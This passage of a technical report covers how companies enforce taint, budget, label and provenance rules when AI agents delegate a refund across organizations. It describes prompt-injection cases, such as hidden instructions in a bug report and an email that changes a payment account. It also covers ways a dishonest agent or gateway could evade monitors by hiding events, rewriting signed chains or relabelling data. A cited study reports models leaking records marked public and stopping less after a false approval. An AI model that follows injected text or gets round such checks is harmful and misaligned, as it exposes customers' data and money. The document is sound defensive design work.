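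A graph can also show what influenced an action. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lets a rule refer to everything that led to an action through any number of steps, including other agents' steps. An email read in one branch would not block a payment in another if no path connects them. Taking the union of taint sets is less precise because it marks the whole task after a merge. But a graph reveals more about A's internal work than a set of labels does, and a missing arrow can hide an influence just as a missing event can.

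Timestamps are an alternative to arrows if the companies' clocks roughly agree. In the model of Basin, Gras and colleagues, the clocks need only be precise enough to decide the rule. For a three-day limit, clocks that agree to within a minute are good enough, except very close to the deadline. The model permits only rules whose verdict doesn't depend on the order of events that share a timestamp. A proof assistant has checked the correctness proof. Reports may still arrive late or never. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) addresses this problem with a monitor designed for unreliable channels. Accurate clocks don't help if A deliberately writes a false time.

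### Dividing a budget

Totals don't merge as easily as sets. Suppose A has paid out $200 when the task splits, and each of two branches then pays $100 and reports a task total of $300. Adding the reports gives $600, and taking the larger one gives $300, but the true total is $400. A can get the correct total by keeping a separate entry for each payer ($200 for A and $100 for each branch) and adding the entries. If a payer's entry arrives more than once, A keeps the larger value.

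Even a correct total comes too late to enforce the $500 cap, because the branches spend money before they report. Suppose A has spent $200, then delegates one refund to B and sends another directly to C. It tells each of them that $300 remains, which is true at the time. B and C each pay out $300, bringing the total to $800. C may also carry out B's payment, but it can't connect the two payments without a shared task identifier.

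If A instead gives each of them $150, the total can't exceed $500, even if B and C never communicate. In general, let *K* be the cap, *s* the amount already spent, and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ the shares that A gives to the branches. The total stays within the cap in any order of events if

*s* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *K*

and every branch stays within its share. A must also deduct the shares from what it may spend itself. B can divide its own share among further agents in the same way, so the method works along a delegation chain of any length.

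Concordat divides budgets of tokens, tool calls and dollars between agents. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so that they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $300 could hand over −$100 and end up with $400. Sikaroudi fixed the bug in the next release. The library also prevents an agent from handing over an unlimited budget for anything its own budget limits. A company that accepts budget shares from outside should itself reject negative amounts and unlimited budgets of this kind.

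With shares, one branch can hold money that another needs. Each of the customer's refunds is $300, so neither B nor C could pay one with a $150 share. A would do better to give the full $300 to one of them and hold back the other refund. B can also return what it doesn't need, as long as it deducts the amount from its own share first. Every return needs an identifier so that A credits it only once, because crediting a duplicate message would add money that doesn't exist.

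Shares also partly solve the problem of omission. B needs only a genuine share, which A can't enlarge by hiding events, so B no longer has to believe that only $200 has gone out. But a dishonest A could still issue shares that total more than $300, and neither B nor C would notice from its own share alone.

A in turn has to trust that B will stay within its share. *On Obligations*, by Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, separates such promises about the future from conditions on the past or present, because nobody can guarantee at the moment of granting access that the promises will be kept. Its example is a promise not to redistribute data, where the other party's actions may not even be observable. *Monitors for Usage Control*, by Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, describes one response, which is to monitor the other party and penalize violations. To do that, A would probably need a contract with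 B and access to C's payment records.

The table below lists the minimum information the sender must pass to the receiver for each kind of rule, assuming they agree on what the facts mean.

| Kind of rule | Least information that must cross | How to merge branches | Can hiding events help the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids an action after some event ("no external send after untrusted content") | one bit | tainted if any branch is | yes |
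| The same, but with endorsement (taint rule) | untrusted sources and endorsed sources | union of each set | yes, by hiding a source |
| Requires an earlier event (order rule) | the approval, with amount and account; if branches run in parallel, also a path from it to the payment | keep all approvals and arrows | no |
| Requires approval by several people | the identities of those who approved | union | no |
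| Requires a recent event ("approved in the last three days") | the latest approval time for each account | later time for each account | no |
| Caps a total (count rule) | a share of the remaining amount; or a task identifier, if one party handles every payment | credit each returned share once | yes, by hiding payments when dividing the rest |
| Depends on what influenced the action | the part of the graph that leads to the action | union of events and arrows | yes for forbidden influences, no for required ones |
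| Unknown to the sender | the agreed facts that the rule uses, or the full log if they aren't enough | as for each fact | depends on the fact |

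## Labelling data and translating labels between organizations

Before A can report which untrusted sources a task has read, its software has to detect when the task reads one. It does this with labels, which travel with the data and record where it came from or who may see it. A's own tools can attach these labels fairly easily. Labelling gets harder when a language model mixes several pieces of data together, and when the result reaches a company that uses different labels or gives the same words different meanings.

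### From a tool's result to an outgoing message

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has an experimental labelling feature called FIDES. According to Microsoft, each label has two independent parts. Integrity is either `trusted` or `untrusted`. Confidentiality is `public`, `private` or `user_identity`, which covers personal data and credentials. When the software combines pieces of data, it keeps the most restrictive value of each part.

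A tool's result can get its label in three ways. The tool can label each item separately, which suits a mailbox search that returns both a colleague's note and a stranger's message. The developer can also declare one integrity value for everything the tool returns. Otherwise the result inherits the combined labels of the tool's inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

A tool that declares nothing is labelled `untrusted` and `public` by default. This fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality, although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed. If A forgot to label its customer database, the private record would count as public, and a confidentiality check would let it out. The default is configurable, and A should probably set a stricter confidentiality label.

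In the refund, the labels could develop as follows.

| Event at A | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts with A's instructions | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| It reads the customer's email | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| It reads the customer's record | trusted, user_identity | untrusted, user_identity |
| It writes the delegation to B | untrusted, user_identity | no change |
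| It receives B's reply | untrusted, user_identity | no change |

Before a tool runs, FIDES compares the context's label with the labels the tool accepts. A developer can block a tool in untrusted contexts or limit how confidential the context can be. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but then labels its context private. The comment tool accepts only public contexts, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person, whether or not the model detected the attack.

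*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which deals with MCP tools, expresses the confidentiality check with sets. An item *x* has a set of labels *ℓ*(*x*), a destination *d* has a clearance *c*(*d*), and *x* may go to *d* only if

*ℓ*(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*).

Suppose B's clearance is {identity, payment}. B may receive a bank account labelled {payment} but not a record labelled {identity, purchase history}. MCP has no field in which a server can declare its clearance, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, so the companies have to keep their own lists of what each partner may receive.

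### Why one label has to cover the whole context

When an ordinary program copies an account number from an email into a form, a monitor can follow the copy and label the form. It can't follow data this way inside a language model. For example, A's assistant might read an email that says "please use my new account from now on" and write to B, "Refund to the most recently added account." A filter that searched for copied text would find almost nothing, even though the email determined where the money went.

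*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem and says that, for now, a model's output has to carry the union of all its input labels. The mediation layer therefore keeps one label for the whole context and copies it onto every message the model writes. This label can only become more restrictive as the model reads.

Saved data needs labels too. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the boundary between an agent and other systems, gives any location the agent writes to the labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Without this rule, if A's assistant saved a summary of the email in the customer's file, another assistant could read it the next day as one of A's own trusted records.

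Taint can follow a message to another agent if software carries the label across. In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent with a separate context. The security layer passed on the taint when the message went through it, and blocked the second agent's critical call. It offered no protection when the first agent paraphrased the instruction over a channel outside the layer. In the refund, A and B have no common layer, so A has to attach the label to its message and B has to read it.

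B's reply also brings taint back to A. B's agent may have read documents that A knows nothing about, and it has read A's tainted request. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists implicit trust among the risks of MCP systems. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses, a valid credential shows that the reply came from B, not that it is safe or correct. A should therefore add B to the task's untrusted sources when the reply arrives, unless A has decided to trust that kind of reply.

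### The MCP proposal for labels on results

MCP has a few annotations, but they describe tools instead of data. `readOnlyHint` means a tool changes nothing, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside parties. The same mailbox tool can return a colleague's note or a scam, and an annotation on the tool doesn't show which one it returned.

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would annotate individual results. Morrow, posting on GitHub as SamMorrowDrums (2025), listed its fields in *SEP-1862*, the discussion of a companion proposal. The fields might work like this in the refund.

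| Field on a result | Possible use in the refund |
|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | "high" on the customer's record |
| `privateHint` | true on the customer's record |
| `openWorldHint` | true on the email |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | true if a mail filter found hidden instructions |
| `attribution` | names the email as the source |

A search result can carry a separate annotation for each item. Requests can also carry annotations, so B's agent could pass the labels on when it calls C's payment tool. The rules for combining annotations, summarized in *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), resemble Microsoft's. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no hint stays "yes" once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. "Session" presumably means the host's conversation with the user, since MCP no longer has protocol sessions. The accumulated attributions are close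 to the set of untrusted sources that the taint rule needs. The rules have no way to lower a label, so A would have to record endorsements separately.

SEP-1913 is still a draft. The project has set up an interest group to compare it with other proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. In late November, the group's Model Context Protocol page still listed as an open question whether results should carry annotations at all. A contributor, kapil8811, proposes a Python implementation in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which includes a demonstration of preventing a leak between several agents. Even if MCP adopts SEP-1913, the proposal would cover only the step from B to C, and A and B would still need an A2A extension.

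Several rival proposals are narrower. The March 2026 Model Context Protocol post on annotations lists separate proposals for `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, and a broader set of annotations for governance. Dumbris describes another idea, splitting `openWorldHint` because it combines two risks, reading untrusted input and sending data out. A new `egressHint` would cover the second risk. The split matters because enforcing a rule such as "no external send after untrusted content" requires detecting both kinds of event.

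*SMCP* (2026) proposes a redesigned protocol in which every session, task, message and tool call must carry a security context or be traceable to one. One of its fields gives the sensitivity of the data. This would fill the gap more completely than optional hints, but only among companies that adopt the protocol.

Microsoft's labels, by contrast, are already implemented, but they belong to one framework and A's own developers decide what they mean. A Microsoft label records integrity as a single trusted-or-untrusted value, whereas SEP-1913 spreads it over several fields and can name the source, which A needs to know when a manager endorses one email but not another. Trust labelling seems to be rare in real products so far. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, found it in eight academic designs but in no production system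 it examined.

### Whether an untrusted server's hint is any use

A server writes its own annotations, and MCP doesn't check them. Under the specification, clients are supposed to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the first annotations were under review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wrote that they would be very useful if they could be trusted, but asked what a client could do with a flag it can't rely on. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. In the resulting specification, every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

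The question has come up again with the newer proposals. Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, commented on an early draft of the governance annotations that it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently when it received them. The Model Context Protocol post now suggests that every new annotation should have a clear effect on what the client does, and it also asks whether the annotation must be trusted to be useful. `readOnlyHint` must be, because a client would use it to skip a confirmation, whereas an untrustworthy title would at worst give a misleading name. According to the post, if an annotation has value only when it is true, its guarantee belongs in authorization, the transport or the runtime instead.

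According to the Model Context Protocol post, hints are more useful as one input to a policy engine that also has other evidence. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy agrees that hints can be one signal among many, but argues that the new proposals only let honest servers express more and don't expose dishonest ones. The distinction between trusted and untrusted servers is also blurred in practice. Most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

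Hosmer's position seems too strict for labels, because a false warning and a false reassurance have different consequences. If an unknown server marks its result as sensitive or malicious, A can believe it at little risk, since the only effect is to restrict what happens next. If the server marks the result as harmless, A should ignore it. Both follow from a simple rule. Let *ℓ*_A be the label that A itself gives to data from this server and *ℓ*_S the label that the server sends. The data gets

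*ℓ*_A ⊔ *ℓ*_S,

where ⊔ means taking the more restrictive value of each part. The server can then tighten A's label but never loosen it. A hostile server could still mark everything as malicious and bring the task to a halt, though it could usually do that by returning errors as well. The rule also doesn't help when a server leaves out a warning, so *ℓ*_A has to be cautious enough on its own.

### What models do with a label they can read

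A label can also be plain text at the top of a document, such as "CONFIDENTIAL", which the model is supposed to respect with no monitor involved. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tests how four models respond to such headers when the models read a record over MCP and can pass it on over A2A.

Each trial began with a local MCP tool returning a synthetic customer record. The model then made one decision, to send a message to a remote A2A agent or to stop. Its instructions forbade it to send confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorized this. Mahapatra wrote ten records, each in three versions that differed only in the header: "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or none. Each version ran four times per model, for 480 trials. A trial counted as a leak if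 the message contained an exact copy of any of six values, such as the customer's name, the account number or an access credential.

| Model | Leaks with confidential header | Leaks with no header | Leaks with public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

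Three of the four models had more leaks under the public header. The difference was largest for claude-sonnet-5, and it appeared in all ten records. That model copied at least one value every time it sent a message, so the header mainly affected whether it sent one. By contrast, gpt-5.6-luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials under every header but copied values only when the record was marked public.

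The study can't show whether a confidential header protects anything. Three models leaked nothing without a header, so a confidential header couldn't have reduced their leaks, and claude-sonnet-5 leaked too rarely for a reduction to be detectable. The check for exact copies misses paraphrases, so a count of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Mahapatra describes the result as an association in one configuration, with one set of instructions and ten invented records. The public header also combines a classification with a permission to share, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

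An earlier experiment by Mahapatra tested the opposite direction: the remote agent's reply falsely stated that an action had prior approval. In the 319 usable trials, no model asked for a tool that would change anything. This was equally true in the control condition, so it isn't evidence that the models resisted the false approval. But claude-sonnet-5 stopped in only 25% of trials after the false approval, compared with 95% in the control condition. Instead of stopping, it often ran a read-only diagnostic tool.

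Mahapatra's records contained no attacks, but the results suggest that a customer could in effect relabel a record by typing "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" into a notes field, if the model takes the text as a label. A's mediation layer should keep labels outside the text and apply them regardless of how the model interprets the headers. This protects A against a compromised model, but a gateway can still strip the label in transit unless something binds it to the message (see "Checking a history that arrives").

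### "Trusted" at A need not mean "trusted" at B

Even if the label arrives intact, A and B may use it differently. A may apply `trusted` to everything in its own databases, including a bank account that a customer typed into a web form, while B may reserve it for payment details that an employee has checked. If B copied A's label, an attacker could bypass the taint rule by entering the new account in the form instead of emailing it.

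Myers and Liskov addressed the confidentiality side of this problem in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997). In their later version, described in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, a label is a set of policies, each with an owner and a list of permitted readers. Somebody may read the data only if every policy permits it. The paper rejects the idea that data has one classification that everybody accepts.

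In the refund, A could label the customer's record {A: A, B}, meaning that A allows itself and B to read it. B labels its secret fraud criteria {B: B}. When B's agent uses both to assess the refund, the result gets both policies, {A: A, B; B: B}, so only B can read it. To send A the result, B removes its own policy, leaving {A: A, B}. B still can't send the result to C, because only A can add C to A's list. Myers and Liskov's example works the same way, with a taxpayer's data and a company's secret database for minimizing taxes.

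They also define when a change of label is safe. Writing *o*(*P*) for the owner of a policy and *R*(*P*) for its readers, data may move from label *L*₁ to label *L*₂, written *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂, if

for every *P* in *L*₁ there is a *P*′ in *L*₂ such that *o*(*P*′) can act for *o*(*P*) and *R*(*P*′) ⊆ *R*(*P*).

Every original policy must therefore remain in force, either unchanged or stricter. The readers include everyone who can act for a listed reader. For example, a manager who has all of an employee's powers can act for that employee. Three companies may not agree on a common list of who can act for whom. Stefan et al. (2012) offer a simpler alternative without a central hierarchy. Each label consists of two logical formulas over the parties' names, one for secrecy and one for integrity.

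The decentralized label model assumes that trustworthy software enforces the labels. Myers and Liskov built the model into an extension of Java whose compiler rejects programs that could break the rules. They acknowledge that a company can't expect confidentiality if its unencrypted data is processed on a platform it doesn't trust. A dishonest B can read A's record and ignore the label.

### How DStar carried labels between machines

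In 2008, DStar applied similar ideas to a network of machines. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières used it in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* to build a web server that ran across several machines, none of which was trusted by all the others. A DStar label is a set of categories. A secrecy category limits who may receive a message, and an integrity category limits who may have sent it. Information may flow from *L*₁ to *L*₂ if *L*₂ contains all the secrecy categories of *L*₁, and *L*₁ contains all the integrity categories of *L*₂. Data can therefore gain secrecy categories and lose integrity categories as it moves, but the reverse requires an exception from the category's owner.

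On each machine, a program called an exporter handles all DStar messages to and from the network. A labelled message travels as follows:

1. The sender's operating system checks that the process may send a message with this label.
2. The sender's exporter translates the local categories into global ones. Each global name includes the public key of the exporter that created the category, so no central authority has to hand out names.
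3. The exporter checks signed certificates showing that the owners of the secrecy categories trust the receiving exporter with them.
4. The receiving exporter checks certificates for any integrity categories, translates the global names into its own local categories and passes the message on. Its operating system then decides which processes may read it.

An attacker who could change the translation between local and global categories might make the receiving machine put the attacker's own category on somebody else's secret, and Zeldovich and colleagues say this would defeat all the exporter's guarantees. A program that links an existing local category to an existing global one must therefore prove that it owns both.

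Companies could copy much of DStar's design. A label such as `a.example/customer-email` shows whose definition applies, which plain `untrusted` does not. B's mediation layer, not its model, can act as the exporter and translate the labels. But DStar relies on each category's owner to decide which machines to trust. If A authorizes B's exporter to handle customer data and B is dishonest, the certificates do not protect that data. DStar limits the damage to the categories whose owners trusted B.

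### A mapping table for the refund

Suppose A uses Microsoft's labels. B calls payment details `payable` or `unchecked` and other data `open` or `restricted`. C marks each payment request `authorized` or `hold` and accepts only the data it needs for the payment. The companies might agree on this translation.

| A's label | What A means by it | B's label on arrival | Treatment when B calls C |
|---|---|---|---|
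| `trusted` | comes from A's own systems, including customer forms | `unchecked` | C marks the payment `hold` |
| `untrusted`, from the customer's email | somebody outside A wrote it | `unchecked`, from A's customer email | C marks the payment `hold` |
| endorsed by A's refund manager: $300 to one account | the manager checked the amount and the account | `payable`, for that amount and account only | C marks the payment `authorized`, if it accepts A's endorsement through B |
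| `public` | anyone may see it | `open` | B may send it if C needs it |
| `private` | internal business data | `restricted` | B does not send it |
| `user_identity` | personal data and credentials | `restricted` | B sends only the name and account, which A has released for payment |
| any label not listed | unknown | `unchecked`, `restricted` | B does not send the data; C marks a payment based on it `hold` |

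The first row closes the web form loophole. The last row applies when A introduces a label that B's software has never seen. *SafeFlow* (2026), a labelling system for groups of agents, similarly rejects output with unrecognized labels and holds back any risky action based on it until registered labels and explicit evidence for release are available.

The table also needs a return direction. Myers and Liskov warn that when two computers enforce labels separately, a round trip between them can launder a label. Here, B's two levels of confidentiality have to represent A's three. If A translated B's `restricted` back into `private`, a `user_identity` value could go to B and return with a weaker label. Let *f* translate from A to B and *g* from B to A. The table is safe for round trips if

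*ℓ* ⊑ *g*(*f*(*ℓ*)) for every label *ℓ* of A's.

So *g* has to turn `restricted` into `user_identity`, the strictest label it might have replaced. As a result, ordinary `private` data also comes back as `user_identity`.

This condition assumes that B applies its labels honestly. A can get a better guarantee from its own records, because it knows what it sent. If A gives each reply at least the combined label of everything it sent to B during the task, B can't weaken that label by returning A's data labelled `open`. This doesn't help with data that B obtained elsewhere, such as from another client.

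### Who may endorse untrusted data

In the decentralized label model, each owner can relax only its own policies, so B may not release A's customer data to C on A's behalf. For integrity, B decides what it trusts. A can state that its refund manager checked the account, but B chooses whether that statement is enough to make the details `payable`. A mapping entry should therefore need A's consent if it lets more parties read the data, and B's consent if it makes the data more trusted. This resembles DStar's requirement that a program own both categories before it links them.

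The endorsement should name the person who gave it. B can then keep its own version of *E*, the set of endorsed sources from the previous section, that includes only endorsements from people it accepts. The same task may then be clean for A but tainted for B. If B's staff call the customer on a known number and confirm the account, B can also endorse the email for its own rules without clearing the label at A.

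Endorsing a decision is safer than endorsing an entire email. If A's manager approves a $300 payment to a particular account, the monitor can let that payment through while the rest of the context stays untrusted. Endorsing the whole email would also cover any hidden instructions the manager may not have noticed. The manager also needs to see where the account number came from. By default, FIDES blocks a tool that violates a policy, but it can instead ask a person for approval, showing the tool's name and the label that caused the violation. Microsoft itself describes these approvals as coarse.

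Some designs let a language model lower a label. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the protected records with a proposed output and permits its release only if the two are unrelated. The second model doesn't receive the original attack, which helps, but it processes text that a compromised model may have written. SafeFlow is stricter because a model's explanation can point to evidence but can't authorize release on its own. If two sources of labels disagree, SafeFlow keeps both sets of labels. *APPA* (2026), another system for controlling information flow in agents, lets a tool require approval from a designated authority before the tool runs. For refunds, where the rule demands an authorized person, a model's verdict should not count as an endorsement.

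### How quickly taint spreads

Labelling the whole context is cautious, and in a long task the caution adds up. If each of *n* steps adds taint with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that the task ends up tainted is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For five steps at 0.2 each, this is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, so about 67% of tasks would end up tainted even though four out of five steps add no taint.

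| Steps in the task | Tainted if *p* = 0.05 | Tainted if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

If A and B each contribute five steps and pass their labels on correctly, the row for ten steps applies. With 1,000 refunds a day, managers would have to review about 890, and many would probably start approving them without reading. The formula overstates the problem if untrusted content tends to collect in the same tasks. In the extreme case, the same 20% of tasks receive all of it, and only those tasks are tainted, however many steps they have.

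Missing labels add to the taint. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of reading something untrusted and an independent 30% chance of using a tool that nobody has labelled. If the software treats unlabelled results as untrusted, the chance of taint per step rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and about 94% of five-step tasks end up tainted. APPA records such results as "Unknown" instead of giving them a default trust level. A can then at least see how much of its taint comes from missing labels, though a payment rule would still have to treat "Unknown" as a reason to stop.

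A can also reduce the number of steps that count. If it can show that a payment depends on only two of the five steps, the share of tainted payments falls to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Tracking direct copies or keeping a graph of influences can provide this evidence, but only where the steps did not share a model's context. A can also keep untrusted text away from the main model. By default, FIDES replaces an untrusted result with a reference, and a second model without tools can read the original and summarize it. The summary still counts as untrusted, and producing it takes an extra model call.

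FIDES can run with enforcement switched off, tracking labels and logging what it would have blocked. A could use this to measure its own rate of taint before enforcing the rule, and B could run a similar trial with A's translated labels to see how many refunds would wait for a person.

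## Signing a record of each step

The facts and labels that A sends to B have so far been plain data, which a gateway could change without B noticing. Digital signatures let B detect such changes. If the signed records also refer to each other, B can check the order in which their authors signed them.

### Signatures and hash chains

A can sign each record with its private key, just as B signs its Agent Card, and B can check the signature with A's public key. In practice, A signs a hash of the record, which is a short value computed from it. A common method, SHA-256, turns any input into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single character of the input gives a very different hash, and the scheme relies on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash.

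If A signs five records separately and a gateway deletes the third, the other four signatures remain valid, so a verifier can't detect the deletion from them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) includes this case in a comparison of designs and finds that a verifier needs at least a signed reference to the previous record to detect it. In a hash chain, this reference is the hash of the previous record, so if somebody deletes or changes a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches.

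A record can also contain the hashes of several earlier records. The records then form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links in which no path leads back to its start.

### The refund as a chain of records

Suppose A's assistant delegates both refunds at once and writes to the customer when B has finished. If both payments go through, the companies produce these records.

| Record | Signed by | Action | Input (hash only) | Output (hash only) | Time | Contains the hash of |
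|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | read email | mailbox query | the email | 10:00:02 | none |
| 2 | A | read customer record | database query | the record | 10:00:04 | 1 |
| 3 | A | delegate first refund | the assistant's context | message to B | 10:00:09 | 2 |
| 4 | A | delegate second refund | the assistant's context | message to B | 10:00:09 | 2 |
| 5 | B | pay first refund | message from A | C's confirmation | 10:00:15 | 3 |
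| 6 | B | pay second refund | message from A | C's confirmation | 10:00:16 | 4 |
| 7 | A | write to customer | B's two replies | the reply | 10:00:20 | 5 and 6 |

Writing *H* for the hash function and *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ for the preceding records, each record *r* and its signature *σ* have the form

*r* = (signer, action, *H*(input), *H*(output), time, *H*(*p*₁), …, *H*(*p*ₖ)), *σ* = Sign(*H*(*r*)).

A sends records 1 to 3 with the first refund. B checks the signatures and the links, then hashes the message it received and compares the result with the output hash in record 3. If a gateway has raised the amount, the two hashes differ. After these checks, B's monitor can apply the agreed rules to the records. It finds an email but no approval, so it refuses the payment.

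B can't tell from the hash of the email that the email is untrusted, so either B has to infer this from the name of the action or A has to add the label as another signed field. None of the formats described below defines a field for taint, though some allow extra fields.

Hashes are also poor at hiding short or predictable data. Anyone who sees the hash of a refund amount can hash all 50,001 amounts from $0.00 to $500.00 and look for the match. A can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it.

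A's mediation layer, not its model, should write the records and hold the signing key. In Liu and Yu's design, the agent neither has the key nor fills in the signed fields. The system in *Bounded Agents* also stores each record before the action runs and blocks any action that lacks one, so a compromised model can't take an unrecorded action within that system.

### What B learns from a valid chain

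If every signature and hash is correct, B knows that the holders of these keys signed exactly these records. B also knows part of the order. A must have had record 2 before it signed record 3, because A can't predict the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet. B can't tell whether record 3 or record 4 came first, because no path connects them and A could have written false times.

The order of the signatures may still differ from the order of events. In the refund example, a manager approved the refund on Monday, before Tuesday's email changed the bank account. If A is dishonest and nobody outside A has seen Monday's records, A can discard them and sign a new chain in which the email comes first, so that the taint rule appears satisfied. Liu and Yu tested three designs, and all three accept such a rewrite when one organization signed all the records involved. But once B has signed record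 5, A can't replace record 3 or anything before it without breaking B's link.

B also doesn't learn whether the records are true or complete. *Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)* (Bates, 2026) explains that a signature proves that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is correct. A can also leave out record 1, sign record 2 with no predecessor, and send a shorter chain that passes every check. A gateway can't shorten the chain this way, because it can't sign a new record 2 in A's name. It can still remove the whole chain, so B has to refuse requests that arrive without one.

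### Execution Context Tokens

*Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) proposed a format similar to the records above. An Execution Context Token (ECT) is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements, and describes one task. It builds on WIMSE, a framework for giving programs verifiable identities, and travels in an HTTP header alongside the agent's identity token. The main fields of an ECT for record 3 would contain the following:

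| Field | Content for record 3 |
|---|---|
| `iss` | the identity of A's agent |
| `aud` | B's agent, the intended recipient |
| `jti` | a unique identifier for this token and its task |
| `wid` (optional) | an identifier for the customer's whole request |
| `exec_act` | `delegate_refund` |
| `par` | the identifier of record 2 |
| `inp_hash`, `out_hash` (optional) | hashes of the context and of the message to B |
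| `iat`, `exp` | time of issue and time of expiry |

B checks that the signature is valid, that A has not revoked the key, and that the token names B as a recipient. B must also have a verified copy of every parent, and no parent may be dated more than about 30 seconds after its child. Following the parents must never lead back to the token itself. If any check fails, B must not carry out the request. Deleting record 2 in transit would therefore block the refund.

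The rules on recipients and expiry cause problems when a task crosses companies. A's assistant read the email before it involved B, so the token for that step would probably not name B as a recipient, and B would have to reject it. A may not even know that B will use C. Tokens should also expire after 5 to 15 minutes, so if a manager takes a day to approve the refund, the token for the email will have expired unless B or a shared ledger verified it earlier. A could avoid both problems by reissuing the tokens for B, but B would then rely on records that A signed long after the events.

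The links are also weaker than hash links, because `par` contains only identifiers. A could sign two different tokens with the same identifier, show one to B and the other to an investigator, and B's record 5 would match both. Verifiers must reject an identifier they have already seen, but this helps only if both tokens reach the same verifier or ledger.

Nennemann acknowledges that agents report on themselves, and that no mechanism can force an agent to declare everything that influenced its output. Nennemann also forbids verifiers from treating a token, or a particular set of parents, as permission to act. B could probably still use a token as a reason to refuse a payment. The order rule is harder to reconcile with this prohibition, since it allows a payment partly because an approval is on record.

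### Two other formats

In Bates's Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP), each record's identifier is the hash of its content, and each record lists its parents' identifiers. ATP separates the issuer, which signs the record, from the agent that acted and the person or service on whose authority it acted. A's mediation layer can therefore sign as issuer and name the assistant as agent. Bates describes this arrangement, in which signing software runs next to the agent, and two others, in which the agent's own program or a central audit service signs.

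For actions such as payments, Bates recommends one record before the action and another after it. If B's software crashes in between, the first record remains as evidence of a payment with an unknown outcome, and a cautious monitor would count that $300 as spent. Two payments whose records match in every field, including the time, get the same identifier, so a verifier applying the count rule may count them as one. B can avoid this by including the order number or a random value in each record.

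ATP verifiers must distinguish between parent records that are invalid, unavailable or deliberately withheld. For example, A could withhold the record of the database lookup and give B only its hash. B could then check that the chain refers to this record, but couldn't read its contents. ATP doesn't define how companies find each other's keys, fetch records or transport them, so A, B and C would have to agree on all three.

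Dalugoda's (2026) *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* describes the current version of a protocol that starts from a person's request. The protocol's token contains the person's identity, the request in natural language and the permissions the person declared. Each delegation then adds a "hop" with the agent's name, the time and a free-text summary of how the agent understood the task. An auditor can use the summaries to find where the task drifted from the request, but it would be hard for a monitor to apply rules to them.

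A single issuer signs every hop. If A issued the token, B's agent would send its hop to A for signing, and A's signature would not show that B agreed with the entry. The issuer must also be reachable whenever an agent delegates, which Dalugoda calls awkward across trust domains. Each signature covers all earlier hops, so nobody without the issuer's key can change or remove a hop in the middle. But anyone can cut hops off the end and the token stays valid, so an agent could hide what its own sub-agents did.

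HDP's design also makes it unsuitable for B's monitor. The October version forbids services from granting, refusing or restricting an action because of a token. Dalugoda removed the earlier pre-action checks after a reviewer, Alan Karp, objected that they amounted to a second access control system. Such a system gives attackers another target, and the main system may wrongly treat its refusals as faults. The concern is reasonable, but applying the refund rules means making access decisions, so the companies would have to pass the facts for those rules in another form and keep HDP for investigations.

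| | Execution Context Tokens | Agent Transaction Protocol | Human Delegation Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | one task, with optional hashes of input and output | one action, with a hash of the input and, optionally, of the output | a person's request and a summary of each delegation |
| Who signs | the agent that did the task | the agent's program, software next to it, or an audit service | the token's issuer, for every hop |
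| Link to earlier steps | identifiers | hashes | each signature covers all earlier hops |
| Can branches merge? | yes | yes | no; each hop has one parent |
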